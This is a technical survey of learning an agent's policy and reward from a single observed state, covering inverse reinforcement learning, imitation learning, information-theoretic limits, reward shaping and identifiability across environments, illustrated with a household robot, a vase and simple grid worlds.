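# Learning a policy from a single observed state: what can and cannot be identified

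## What it means to learn a policy from one observed state

Learning a policy from a single observed state is a problem in machine learning, and psychology has a closely related one. A person has been acting in an environment for some time. A learner then sees the environment at one moment, with no record of the person's actions, and tries to infer how the person behaves and perhaps what they want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) posed the problem for household robots in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, and their main example is a room with a vase in it.

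Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break a vase on the shortest route. When the robot arrives, the vase is intact, although Alice has been walking around the room for a long time. Relatively few ways of walking around would leave a vase in the middle of the floor intact, so she was probably following one of them, and probably because she cared about the vase. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) argues that if Alice hadn't cared about the vase, she would likely have broken it at some point, and if she had wanted it broken, she would certainly have broken it. The robot can't infer whether she likes walking on the room's carpets, because they would look the same either way.

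Suppose that an Alice who doesn't care about the vase steps on it in one crossing out of five, and that an Alice who cares never does. After one crossing, the careless Alice leaves the vase intact with probability 0.8, so an intact vase is only weak evidence that she cares. After twenty crossings, that probability falls to 0.8^20, or about 0.012, and an intact vase is about 87 times as likely if she cares. The strength of the inference therefore depends heavily on how long Alice was there, which the robot does not see. The inference also assumes that nobody replaced a broken vase.

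### The terms, in one room

A *state* is a full description of the room at one moment, including where Alice stands, where the carpets lie, and whether the vase is whole. It also includes the velocity of anything that is moving, so a state can contain more information than a photograph. An *action* is what Alice does in one time step, such as moving one square to the left. The *dynamics* are the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to each next state s′. In this room, stepping onto the vase breaks it and no action mends it. The robot has to know the dynamics because, as Shah and colleagues point out, it is hard to tell without them whether people brought about a feature of the room.

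A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. It covers every state, including corners of the room Alice has never stood in. A *reward function* r(s) attaches a number to each state according to how much she wants it. Shah and colleagues build that number from *features*, which are measured properties f(s) such as the number of broken vases or whether Alice is on a carpet, and *weights* θ that set how much each one counts:

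r(s) = θᵀf(s)

The reward is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. If Alice's weights are −5 for broken vases and 0 for carpets, she dislikes broken vases and is indifferent to carpets. Limiting the reward to a short list of features is important. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) warn in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* that a reward free to take any form could fit a single state in a useless way, by rewarding exactly that state and nothing else.

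The last ingredient connects wanting to doing. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking a in s, and β sets how strongly the agent favours actions with higher Q. With β = 1, the agent chooses an action about 148 times less often than a better one if its Q is 5 lower, but nearly as often if its Q is only 0.1 lower. So Alice may wander, but she will rarely walk into the vase. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) distinguish two versions of the formula in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. One calculates Q by assuming that all later actions are optimal. The other, the "maximum causal entropy" policy that Shah and colleagues use, has a softened Q that also rewards randomness in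 later choices. In both versions, each guess about θ implies a probability for every action and, through the dynamics, for every state the robot might find.

### Copying behaviour and explaining it

*Imitation learning* means learning a policy from data about a proficient agent, called the expert (here, Alice). Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define the task as approximating the expert's policy from such a dataset. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the learner to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. This method is fragile because one wrong prediction can take the learner into a state that no demonstration covered, where its next action is little better than a guess (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Learning from Observation*).

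*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) first infers a reward function that would make the expert's behaviour sensible, then computes a policy from it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the difference between copying behaviour and inferring its reward as "how" against "why". Knowing the reward helps when circumstances change. If someone moves the vase, a memorised route is useless, but a negative weight on broken vases still applies. The problem has no unique answer, however, because many rewards can explain one policy and more than one policy can explain the same demonstrations. Shah and colleagues call their version "IRL from a single state". Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), searches for reward weights under which the pasts that end in the observed state are likely.

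### From full records down to one state

The richest data are state-action trajectories, which list every state Alice was in and what she did there. With unlimited data, the learner knows ρ(s, a), the long-run frequency with which she is in s and does a (conventionally with later moments counting for less). Dividing this by the frequency of s gives π(a | s). Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) prove in *Matching Multiple Experts* that two policies with the same ρ agree in every state they visit. The theorem doesn't cover unvisited states, and the data contain no information about what Alice would do in them.

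A demonstration without its actions is a sequence of states, like a film of Alice crossing the room. In *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018) had in mind online tutorial videos, which show what happens but not the demonstrator's control signals. Their learner first tries out actions with its own body, then fits a model of P(a | s, s′) and uses it to infer the missing actions. According to *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025), the states preserve all the information about the actions if transitions are deterministic and invertible, so that only one action could have caused each step. Otherwise, several actions could explain the same step. If Alice stays put in a corner, she may have pushed against either wall or done nothing. Torabi, Warnell and Stone accept this ambiguity in *Generative Adversarial Imitation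 from Observation* (2019) because they want the imitator to have the same effect on the environment as the demonstrator, whatever actions it uses.

Losing the order of the states makes the policy even harder to identify. *Diffusing States and Matching Scores* (2024) learns from an unordered set of expert states and describes this as harder than the usual setting. Burnwal and colleagues show why with an expert who moves clockwise around a circle. An imitator moving counterclockwise visits every point as often as the expert does but behaves differently. In *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025), Huey, Wang and colleagues trained simulated robots from videos whose timing did not match the robots' own. On one set of tasks, a reward for covering the frames in the right order gave an average normalised return of 0.50, compared with 0.11 for the best method that matched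 individual frames.

A single transition (s, a, s′) gives the learner only one draw from Alice's policy, in one state. A single observed state doesn't include even that one action, so the learner has to infer anything about her actions using the dynamics and assumptions about how she chooses.

Skalse and colleagues show that anything computed from a data source is at least as ambiguous about the reward as the source itself, which makes most of this ordering exact. Deleting the actions from a trajectory leaves a sequence of states, and deleting all but one of those leaves a single state, so neither step can add information. The rule does not rank a long sequence of states against one transition with its action, because neither can be computed from the other, but the sequence will usually be more informative.

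### Four ways to come by a single state

The phrase "a single expert state" does not specify how the learner came to observe that state rather than another. An *observation model* is an assumption about this, and the literature contains at least four.

For Shah and colleagues the observed state s_0 is the last state of a journey. Alice set out from an unseen start state s_-T and acted for T steps, and the probability of s_0 under weights θ is a sum over every past that could have ended there:

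p(s_0 | θ) = Σ p(past, s_0 | θ)

Under this model, the state reflects the accumulated effects of Alice's actions. At each step she could have broken the vase or put another apple in the basket, so the learner can infer what she worked for and what she avoided. To do this, it needs some idea of T and of the starting state. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, Alice walks out of San Francisco airport, and which flight she took depends on whether she began in New York or Tokyo. People also don't necessarily like the state they leave behind. Bob's room, for example, may be a mess because he is too busy to clean it.

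The observed state can also come from a random moment in the middle of a run. Lindner and colleagues, for example, trained policies for simulated robots and sampled states from the resulting runs. The chance of drawing a state then grows with the time the expert spends in it, so the learner can treat the state as typical. But the state may be only a step toward the goal. A running robot may be observed in mid-air, even though staying in the air is not part of its task. The same algorithm can handle this case, since any moment is the end of the run up to that point.

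A third possibility is that the expert has left, and the learner finds only a trace. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger study how people infer the thoughts of someone they never saw. They hypothesise that observers mentally reconstruct the behaviour that produced the evidence. *Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024) reviews more broadly how people get social information from physical surroundings. The learner must now also decide whether anybody acted at all. Lindner and Shah give the example of an elaborate house of cards, which somebody must have put a lot of effort into building. A broken vase is harder to interpret, because a cat could have broken it. Traces are good evidence that someone was present and made an effort, but poorer evidence of when they came or where they went next.

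Finally, someone may choose the state deliberately to show how things should end up. The learner can then treat the state as wanted because it was chosen, without reasoning about the past. But it doesn't learn how the expert would reach the goal or which details of the state matter. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that their robot's starting state is not of this kind, since no designer chose it. A robot that mistook Bob's messy room for a goal state would try to keep it messy.

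### What counts as having learned it

Something is *identifiable* if the full probability distribution of the data determines it uniquely. A learner would know this distribution after endless observations of the same kind. Something is *partially identifiable* if the distribution only narrows it to a set of candidates. For rewards, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calls this set the feasible set. Each new piece of evidence rules some rewards out, leaving only those consistent with all the evidence.

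How much a large feasible set matters depends on the learner's goal. The learner may want to recover Alice's policy, meaning her action probabilities in every state, or the reward behind that policy, or it may only want to do some task of its own well enough. It can succeed at its own task without recovering the policy or the reward. The robot could be wrong about which way Alice walks round the vase, not know how she feels about carpets, and still get to the purple door without breaking anything. Skalse and colleagues state the general principle that ambiguity does no harm when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the application at hand.

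Lazzati and Metelli turn this into a quantity. For each choice x open to the learner, find the reward r in the feasible set under which x does worst, and call the shortfall L(r, x). Then take the choice whose worst case is mildest:

min over x of max over r of L(r, x)

Lazzati and Metelli call the result the "uninformativeness" of the evidence for that application. Suppose the robot knows only that breaking a vase lowers Alice's reward by somewhere between 0 and 10, and that a detour lowers it by 1. If the robot walks straight through, it may lose 9 compared with the best choice. If it goes round, it loses at most 1. It should therefore go round if it must pick one route without randomizing, and the uninformativeness is 1, even though the evidence barely narrows the weight on vases. Lazzati and Metelli adopt this cautious rule because they assume no prior probabilities over rewards, whereas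 a learner with a prior could average over the possible rewards.

Limits on identifiability come from the kind of data observed, though they are easily mistaken for a shortage of data. Bergerault and colleagues construct a game in which two cooperating players move among three states. The expert pair and an imitating pair both spend exactly a third of their time in each state. Yet the expert pair earns an average of 2/3 per step and the imitators −1, because the rewards depend on which moves the players make between states, so a longer list of visited states would not help.

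A single observed state is limited both because it is only one sample and because it is a sample of states rather than actions. Which limitation matters depends on the observation model. If the robot only photographs the room after Alice has gone home, no number of photographs will show whether she likes carpets. If it takes enough photographs at random moments while she is in the room, they will show how often she stands on a carpet, so the only problem with a single photograph is the sample size.

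## How much of a policy one state can determine

A policy covers every state, but the learner observes only one. Suppose Alice walks on a 10-by-10 grid and can step in four directions, and her state is the square she is on. A deterministic policy, which always picks the same action in the same state, assigns one of four actions to each of the 100 squares. There are 4^100 such policies, or about 1.6 × 10^60, so identifying one takes log2(4^100) = 200 bits. (One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.) The observed state has only 100 possible values, so it carries at most log2(100), or about 6.6 bits.

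The general version of this argument is short:

I(π; s_0) ≤ H(s_0) ≤ log2|S|

Here I(π; s_0) is the mutual information, the average amount by which seeing s_0 reduces the learner's uncertainty about the policy π. The entropy H(s_0) is the learner's uncertainty about the state before observing it, and |S| is the number of states. The inequality holds for any dynamics, observation model and prior.

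Describing the room in more detail widens the gap between the information one state provides and the information needed to specify a policy. With ten vases on the floor, each either whole or broken, there are 100 × 2^10 = 102,400 states. Observing one state gives at most 16.6 bits, but specifying a deterministic policy takes 204,800 bits.

### The chance of naming the right policy

Fano's inequality turns a shortage of information into a minimum rate of error. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give this form of it for a learner who must name one of M equally likely hypotheses:

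P(wrong) ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log2 M

I is the information, in bits, that the learner's guess contains about the true policy. The learner computes the guess from the state, so the guess can't contain more information about the policy than the state does, and I is at most 6.6. With M = 4^100, the learner is wrong with probability at least 1 − 7.6/200, or 96%.

The learner's chance of identifying the whole policy is far below the 4% that Fano's inequality allows. The inequality limits only the average information, and an average of 6.6 bits is compatible with learning all 200 bits one time in thirty and nothing otherwise. A state with 100 possible values can't provide information in that way. The learner has one guess for each state it might see, so it can name at most 100 of the 4^100 policies, and its chance of being right is at most 100/4^100, or about 6 × 10^-59.

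A formula in *Quantifying Membership Privacy via Information Leakage* (2020) gives the same answer. It takes the highest probability that any hypothesis assigns to each possible observation and adds these up. The sum is the largest factor by which an observation can multiply the chance of a correct guess, and here it can't exceed 100. The logarithm of the sum is the "maximal leakage", and *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) shows that keeping maximal leakage small is a stricter requirement than keeping mutual information small.

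Identifying the exact policy is a strict requirement, so suppose the learner only has to get the action right on at least half of the squares. A blind guess gets 25 squares right on average and reaches 50 about once in 15 million tries. Seeing one state can raise the chance of reaching 50 at most a hundredfold, to about seven in a million.

These figures depend on the uniform prior, under which every table of actions is equally likely. If the learner already knows that Alice is heading for one of three doors by a particular shortest route, it needs only log2(3), or about 1.6, bits to identify her policy. If it finds her at the end of her journey, the square she is standing on identifies the door, and the door determines her action on every square. Only 1.6 bits of the policy then come from the state, and the rest comes from the assumption about her routes. A policy trained in advance on other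 tasks can also provide such prior information.

One state may not provide even the 1.6 bits needed to identify one of three equally likely doors. Suppose each route has ten squares, the first five are common to all three routes, and the learner sees Alice at a random moment on the way. Half the time she is on the shared squares and the learner can only guess, while the rest of the time her position identifies the door. Overall, the learner names the right door with probability 2/3, and the state carries an average of 0.8 bits about the door.

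### Walking round a ring

If every state supplied its full 6.6 bits, 31 separate observations could cover the 200 bits. But separate states can supply much less than that, however many the learner collects. The clockwise walker and counterclockwise imitator that Burnwal and colleagues describe are an extreme case.

Give the ring 12 positions. One policy always steps clockwise, the other always steps anticlockwise, and the agent is equally likely to start anywhere. Under either policy exactly one position leads into each position, so after any number of steps all 12 are still equally likely:

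p(s | clockwise) = p(s | anticlockwise) = 1/12

Any position the learner sees is as likely under one policy as under the other, so seeing it doesn't change the odds between them. Seeing one state from each of a million separate runs wouldn't change the odds either. The direction is therefore not identifiable from single states. The mutual information between the direction and a single state is zero, even though a state with 12 values could carry up to 3.6 bits.

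Two successive states, observed in order, are enough to distinguish the clockwise policy from the counterclockwise one. Observing position 3 and then position 4 has probability 1/12 under the clockwise policy and zero under the other. Without their order, the two positions are equally likely under both policies. If the agent moves the wrong way one time in five, a single pair favours one direction by only 4 to 1, but three successive steps in the same direction favour it by 64 to 1.

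A single state can also reveal the direction if the learner knows enough about the past. If the agent started at position 12 and took three steps, it is now at 3 or at 9, depending on the policy. After six steps, it is at 6 under either policy, so the state does not reveal the direction. The state is also uninformative if the learner knows the starting position but thinks any number of steps from 1 to 11 equally likely. Knowing the start state and the horizon T, which Reward Learning by Simulating the Past takes as given, can therefore let the learner identify the direction when the state would otherwise reveal nothing about it. Including velocity in the state would also help, since a moving agent's velocity shows its direction.

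### States the expert never visited

Complete trajectories, with their order and their actions, remove the ambiguity of the ring but leave another gap. The probability of a trajectory under a policy π is

p(s_1) × π(a_1 | s_1) × P(s_2 | s_1, a_1) × π(a_2 | s_2) × …

and π appears in it only at states on the trajectory. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that all deterministic policies that copy the expert on the visited states therefore have equal likelihood. A learner that began with a uniform prior over such policies still thinks every action equally likely in every unvisited state.

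They also work out what this ignorance can cost. The learner gets N trajectories of T steps each, with actions, and the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. The shortfall is the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's. For any learner, there is an environment and a deterministic expert for which the expected shortfall is at least of the order of

min{T, |S|T²/N}

In the environment used to prove this bound, only the expert's action earns a point, and it moves the agent to a new random state. Any other action leads to a state with no reward and no way out. The learner has T chances to make its first mistake, and an early mistake loses it nearly T points, which is why the bound contains a factor of T².

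When N = 1, the second term becomes |S|T², which is at least T, so the minimum is T, the most reward that can be lost. Up to a constant factor, one complete demonstration therefore guarantees nothing in the worst case.

The original construction starts the agent in each rare state with probability 1/(N + 1), so it can have at most two rare states when N = 1. *World Action Planner* (2026) notes this constraint and uses a slightly modified version that also works with few demonstrations.

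Suppose a task has 100 ordinary states, all equally likely after each correct move, with four actions and 100 steps, and the expert earns 100 points. If the expert's policy may change from step to step, the demonstration covers only one of the 100 states at each step. The learner has therefore seen the right action with probability 0.01 and otherwise picks an action at random, so it survives each step with probability 0.26 and earns about 0.35 points in total.

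A learner that sees only the last state of a demonstration can't do better in the worst case than one that sees the whole demonstration, because the second learner could ignore everything except the last state.

The household robot in the vase example has an advantage because it knows the dynamics. Rajaraman and colleagues prove a weaker lower bound for such learners, min{T, |S|T/N}, but this is still T when N = 1. In the example used to prove this bound, the agent stays in its starting state for the whole episode, and only the expert's action earns reward. Knowing this doesn't help the learner find that action. With 100 equally likely starting states and four actions, it loses about 74% of the reward. Knowing the dynamics is more useful when there are more demonstrations. Their algorithm copies the expert's actions in some of the visited states and elsewhere tries to match how often the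 expert reaches each state, which improves the guarantee by a factor of at least √T.

### Shorter lists of candidates

These bounds allow the expert to follow any table of actions at all. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, assume instead that the learner has a list Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's. For deterministic experts, they prove that behaviour cloning with a logarithmic loss has a shortfall of at most the order of

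R log|Π| / N

where R is the largest possible total reward. So the number of demonstrations that suffices grows with the number of bits it takes to pick one policy from the list. Simply knowing that the expert uses the same table at every step shortens the list enough to replace T² by T in the guarantee. In the dead-end environment, it means that one demonstration reveals the action in about 63 of the 100 states. The learner then earns about 2.7 points instead of 0.35, which is better but still dismal.

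A short list of candidate policies doesn't guarantee that one demonstration is enough. Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound proportional to T/N that holds with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, even if the learner knows the dynamics and can question the expert as it goes. Suppose the two candidates differ only in a room that Alice rarely enters. A single bit would tell the learner which candidate is correct, but the demonstration probably doesn't contain it. One state is enough to choose among the three doors only because each policy leads Alice to a different final square.

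### What interaction adds

The learner may also be able to practise in the environment without seeing any rewards. In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) conclude from their lower bounds that the learner learns the dynamics from practice, while demonstrations help it estimate the reward, which would make practice a poor substitute for demonstrations.

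The rates in Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, fit this picture. After K practice episodes and N demonstrations, their bound on the error is of the order of 1/K + 1/N for fixed settings of the algorithm. More practice shrinks the first term as far as one likes, but with one demonstration the second term stays where it is. (Their error measure includes penalties on the learned reward and on departures from a reference policy, so it isn't the plain shortfall.)

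An agent that is also rewarded for exploring can perform well from few demonstrations without having learned much about the expert. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) reward their agent partly for imitating the expert and partly for exploring, including a bonus for transitions that a model trained on the demonstrations predicts badly. The agent outperformed the expert on Atari games and simulated robot tasks. The paper also describes an earlier system that learned from only part of one game. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a curiosity bonus of this kind can lead an agent to optimise something the demonstrations don't imply.

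A learner gains more from questioning the expert than from practising alone. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin et al., 2026) studies a learner that asks what the expert would do in states it has reached itself. This learner needs only a short list of candidates for the expert's value function Q, even if the list of possible policies is enormous. Without such questions, the learner may need a number of demonstrations proportional to |S|/ε to get within ε of the expert's reward, even with only two candidates for Q.

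In one simulation, the learner's reward approached the expert's, but the distribution of its trajectories got no closer to the expert's. The number of equally good policies in that environment grew exponentially with the number of states, and the learner did not need to identify the one the expert was using.

### Whether the missing bits matter

That simulation supports the objection to the counting argument that most of the 200 bits concern choices nobody will ever have to make. Suppose Alice walks from one corner of the floor to the opposite one in 18 steps, standing on 19 squares. The other 81 squares account for 162 of the 200 bits, and a learner that starts in the same corner and stays on her route doesn't need those bits.

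The route hardly matters, because 48,620 routes are equally short. The learner only needs the destination, which is one of 100 squares and so takes at most 6.6 bits, the same amount of information that one state can carry. A single state is therefore enough if Alice has arrived and cares only about being there, and the learner knows the dynamics.

The objection is weaker when the learner may start in a new state. If the expert and the learner each start in state s with probability p(s), the chance that the learner starts in a different state from a single demonstration is 1 − Σ p(s)². With 100 equally likely starting states, the chance is 99%, although the demonstration may still pass through the learner's starting state later. If both start at the front door 95% of the time, the chance is below 10%, and the missing bits rarely matter at the start.

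Disturbances cause similar trouble. If something pushes the learner off its route with probability 0.05 at each step, it will leave the route at least once in about 60% of 18-step walks. A memorised route is then no help. A learner that knows the destination can plan a new route, but only by assuming that Alice has no other preferences about the squares it now crosses. Her final position may not show whether she was avoiding a carpet there. (Full records of her behaviour would narrow this down, but they still leave the reward ambiguous.)

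The harm from a wrong guess depends on whether the learner can recover from it. Foster and colleagues measure this by the most reward a single wrong action can lose if the agent follows the expert's policy from then on. On an open floor, a step in the wrong direction adds about two steps to the route. A step onto a vase loses the vase's full value, even if the agent follows Alice's policy afterwards. Small losses can still add up if the learner repeats its mistake at every step, and the T/N lower bound holds even where each mistake loses at most one point.

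For robots with continuous movements, the disturbance can be the learner's own imprecision. Its actions never match the expert's exactly, so it soon reaches states that the expert never visited. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs systems in which the effects of a single push die away quickly and the expert acts smoothly. Even so, if the learner's policy is smooth and deterministic, its error when it acts exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, T. If the system is unstable, no method that relies on demonstrations alone can avoid this exponential growth.

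Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain behaviour cloning works when the expert's trajectories are spread widely enough over the surrounding states. A single observed state can't provide that spread. Their negative results apply to learners that don't know the dynamics. A learner that knows them can in principle avoid compounding errors, though the computation required may be impractical.

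## Why complete behaviour still leaves the goal ambiguous

A single state provides only a few bits of information. But even with Alice's complete policy, which would let it predict her perfectly, the learner couldn't determine what she wants, because different rewards can produce the same policy.

A learner that observes a single state has the same problem, because Alice's goals affect the state she leaves behind only through her actions. If two rewards produce the same policy, any preference between them has to come from the prior.

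### Rewards that explain anything

Ng and Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000 and asked which rewards make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their answer as a condition that must hold for every action a:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each state, and P_π and P_a contain the transition probabilities under the policy and under action a. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward n steps away count γⁿ times as much as one now. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent expects from each state if it follows its policy. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the policy's action leads to a future at least as good as any other action does.

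A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any observed behaviour, because every action then leads to the same total reward and is therefore optimal. The same holds for any constant reward. Amin and Singh point out that observing the agent in more environments never rules out such rewards.

The units of reward are also arbitrary, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard this kind of ambiguity as superficial. They are more concerned with rewards that differ in other ways but make the same observed policy optimal. They show that a learner who can choose the environments freely can remove this second kind of ambiguity with a small number of experiments.

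A Boltzmann-rational agent's behaviour reveals more about its reward. If Alice's reward were constant and the same actions were available everywhere, she would choose all her actions equally often, so a consistent preference for some actions shows that her reward isn't constant. Doubling her rewards would make her worse mistakes rarer, so the frequency of those mistakes is evidence about the scale of her rewards. But doubling β has exactly the same effect, so the learner has to know β to infer the scale. Even then, it can't tell whether a constant has been added to every reward, because that doesn't change her behaviour.

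### Moving reward from one moment to another

A larger ambiguity remains even if the learner knows β. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called a potential, and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

where E[Φ(s′)] is the expected potential of the next state. This change is called *potential shaping*. To see what it does, write V(s) for the value of being in s, and suppose that shaping raises this value by Φ(s) in every state. The new value of an action is then

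Q′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] + γE[V(s′) + Φ(s′)] = Q(s, a) + Φ(s)

Every action's Q-value in s rises by Φ(s), so the value of s also rises by Φ(s), as supposed. In the Boltzmann formula, the factor exp(βΦ(s)) appears for every action and cancels, so the policy stays the same. The argument works for both the ordinary and the softened Q.

Over a long run, Alice loses at each step what she gained from the potential at the step before. Only Φ of her starting state remains in the total, and she can't change where she started.

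Two such rewards can look quite different. For example, suppose Alice moves between a hall and a study, each with a red door and a blue door. From either room, the red door leads to the study and the blue door leads to the hall. Let γ = 0.5 and β = 1. Alice may like the study and get a reward of 1 for each step she begins there, or she may not care about rooms but like red doors and get 0.5 each time she uses one. The second reward is the first after shaping, with Φ = 0 for the hall and Φ = −1 for the study.

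| Room and door | Reward if she likes the study | Q | Reward if she likes red doors | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, red | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Hall, blue | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Study, red | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Study, blue | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The table uses the ordinary Q, which assumes optimal choices later. The red door has a Q-value 0.5 higher than the blue door in both rooms and under both rewards. Alice therefore takes the red door with probability e^0.5/(e^0.5 + 1), or about 62%, whichever explanation is true.

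Now suppose a builder swaps the doors, so that red leads to the hall and blue to the study. Alice will take the blue door 62% of the time if she likes the study, but will go on taking the red one if she likes red doors. Suppose she likes the study, but her robot has concluded that she likes red doors. The robot will always use the red door. If it starts in the hall, it will never reach the study, and will earn 0 by her standards when it could have earned 1.

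The two explanations predict different behaviour after the swap because one attaches the reward to the door and the other to the place. A reward of 0.5 for *arriving* in the study would also have fitted Alice's original behaviour, since arriving in the study and using a red door were the same event in the original house, but it would still lead the robot to the study after the swap. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let rewards depend on the next state as well. They note that such a reward is interchangeable with its average over next states only under one particular set of dynamics.

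### How much the policy leaves open

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) describe every reward that fits a given policy. They assume an agent with the softened Q, and rewards that depend on the state and the action. For any function v of the state, exactly one reward produces the policy π and has v as its value function:

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

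The policy determines the first term but not v. Changing v is potential shaping, so for this kind of agent in a fixed environment, shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity. If v is zero, the reward is the logarithm of Alice's action probabilities. On this explanation, she likes each step more the more likely she is to take it, and never works toward anything.

Counting the numbers gives the same result. On the 10-by-10 floor with four actions, a reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies 300 independent probabilities, three per square, because the four in each square must add up to 1. That leaves 100 numbers, one per square, that the policy does not determine.

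Restricting the form of the reward can remove this freedom. Shah and colleagues make the reward depend only on features of the state, which rules out a taste for red doors. In the two-room house, a 62% preference for the red door then implies that a step in the study is worth exactly 1 more than a step in the hall. But this conclusion depends on the restriction. If Alice does like red doors, the learner will still reach it with the same confidence.

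A deadline also helps. At her last step, Alice has only the immediate reward and the value of the final state to consider, so her choice reflects the immediate reward more directly. Cao and colleagues prove that if the reward stays the same over time and the learner knows the value of the final state, a finite-horizon policy can identify the reward up to a constant. Their conditions hold, for example, if Alice starts in a corner of the 10-by-10 floor, can stand still there, moves without slipping, and acts for at least 19 steps. But the learner needs her action probabilities at every step of the countdown, which a single final state doesn't supply.

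### Copying at home and acting elsewhere

The ambiguity is harmless if the learner uses the reward in the environment where it learned it. Shaping adds the same amount to the expected total reward of every policy from a given starting state, so all the rewards that fit Alice's behaviour rank policies the same way. Skalse and Abate reach this conclusion for all the standard models of behaviour. They also find that nothing guarantees success once the environment changes.

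Researchers often infer a reward so that they can apply it in new circumstances. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives an example from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with so little variation that Danes' past behaviour can't show what a lower tax would do. Economists instead estimated what car owners want and simulated their choices under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

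A household robot is also in a new environment, even if it stands in the same room as Alice. It has a different body, so the same command can have different effects, and it may have a task she never performed.

### Watching the same person in two environments

Seeing Alice before and after the builder's visit would settle whether she likes the study or red doors. Cao and colleagues work out when a second environment is enough. Let γ and E belong to the first environment and γ̃ and Ẽ to the second. They call the pair *value-distinguishing* if the equation

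w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

can hold for every state and action only when w or w̃ is constant. Each side is a change to the reward that leaves behaviour the same in one environment. The condition says that no change, apart from adding a constant, can go unnoticed in both. If it holds, and the agent has the same reward in both environments, the two policies identify that reward up to a constant. The two-room house before and after the swap meets the condition.

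The second environment may differ only in the discount factor. Suppose the builder never comes, but Alice becomes less patient and γ falls to 0.25. She now takes the red door only 56% of the time if she likes the study, because the door's benefit comes a step later, but still 62% of the time if she likes the door itself.

But two discount factors aren't always enough. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces the condition of Cao and colleagues with an equivalent one that a computer can check, based on the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors. When only the discount factor differs, the test fails if some non-constant function of the state has an expected next value that doesn't depend on the agent's action. In a 100-square grid world, the test succeeded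 and the researchers recovered the reward up to a constant, both from two discount factors and from two levels of randomness in the agent's movements.

Some preferences stay hidden however many environments the learner sees. Suppose the state includes the weather, which Alice can't affect. She may love sunshine or hate it, but she gets the same sunshine whatever she does, so the preference never affects her behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that a single variable of this kind, which they call *exogenous*, makes it impossible to recover the reward from any number of experts, even if they live in different climates. The missing preference matters if a robot can affect what Alice couldn't, for example by choosing where she goes on holiday.

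The learner may not need to resolve the remaining ambiguity in the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that the rewards consistent with two experts all lead to optimal behaviour in a third environment exactly when observing an expert there would not rule out any more of them. They tested this in a grid world where wind pushes the agent. Observing four experts, each under a different wind pattern, left the reward ambiguous but was enough for the learner to behave optimally under a fifth pattern.

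### Priors and larger samples

When several rewards remain possible, the learner can choose among them with a prior. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) study rewards that change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse because every time step adds new free values. One of their priors is that people rarely change their minds. Their algorithm works backwards from the end, fitting one constant reward to as long a stretch as possible before starting a new one. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes.

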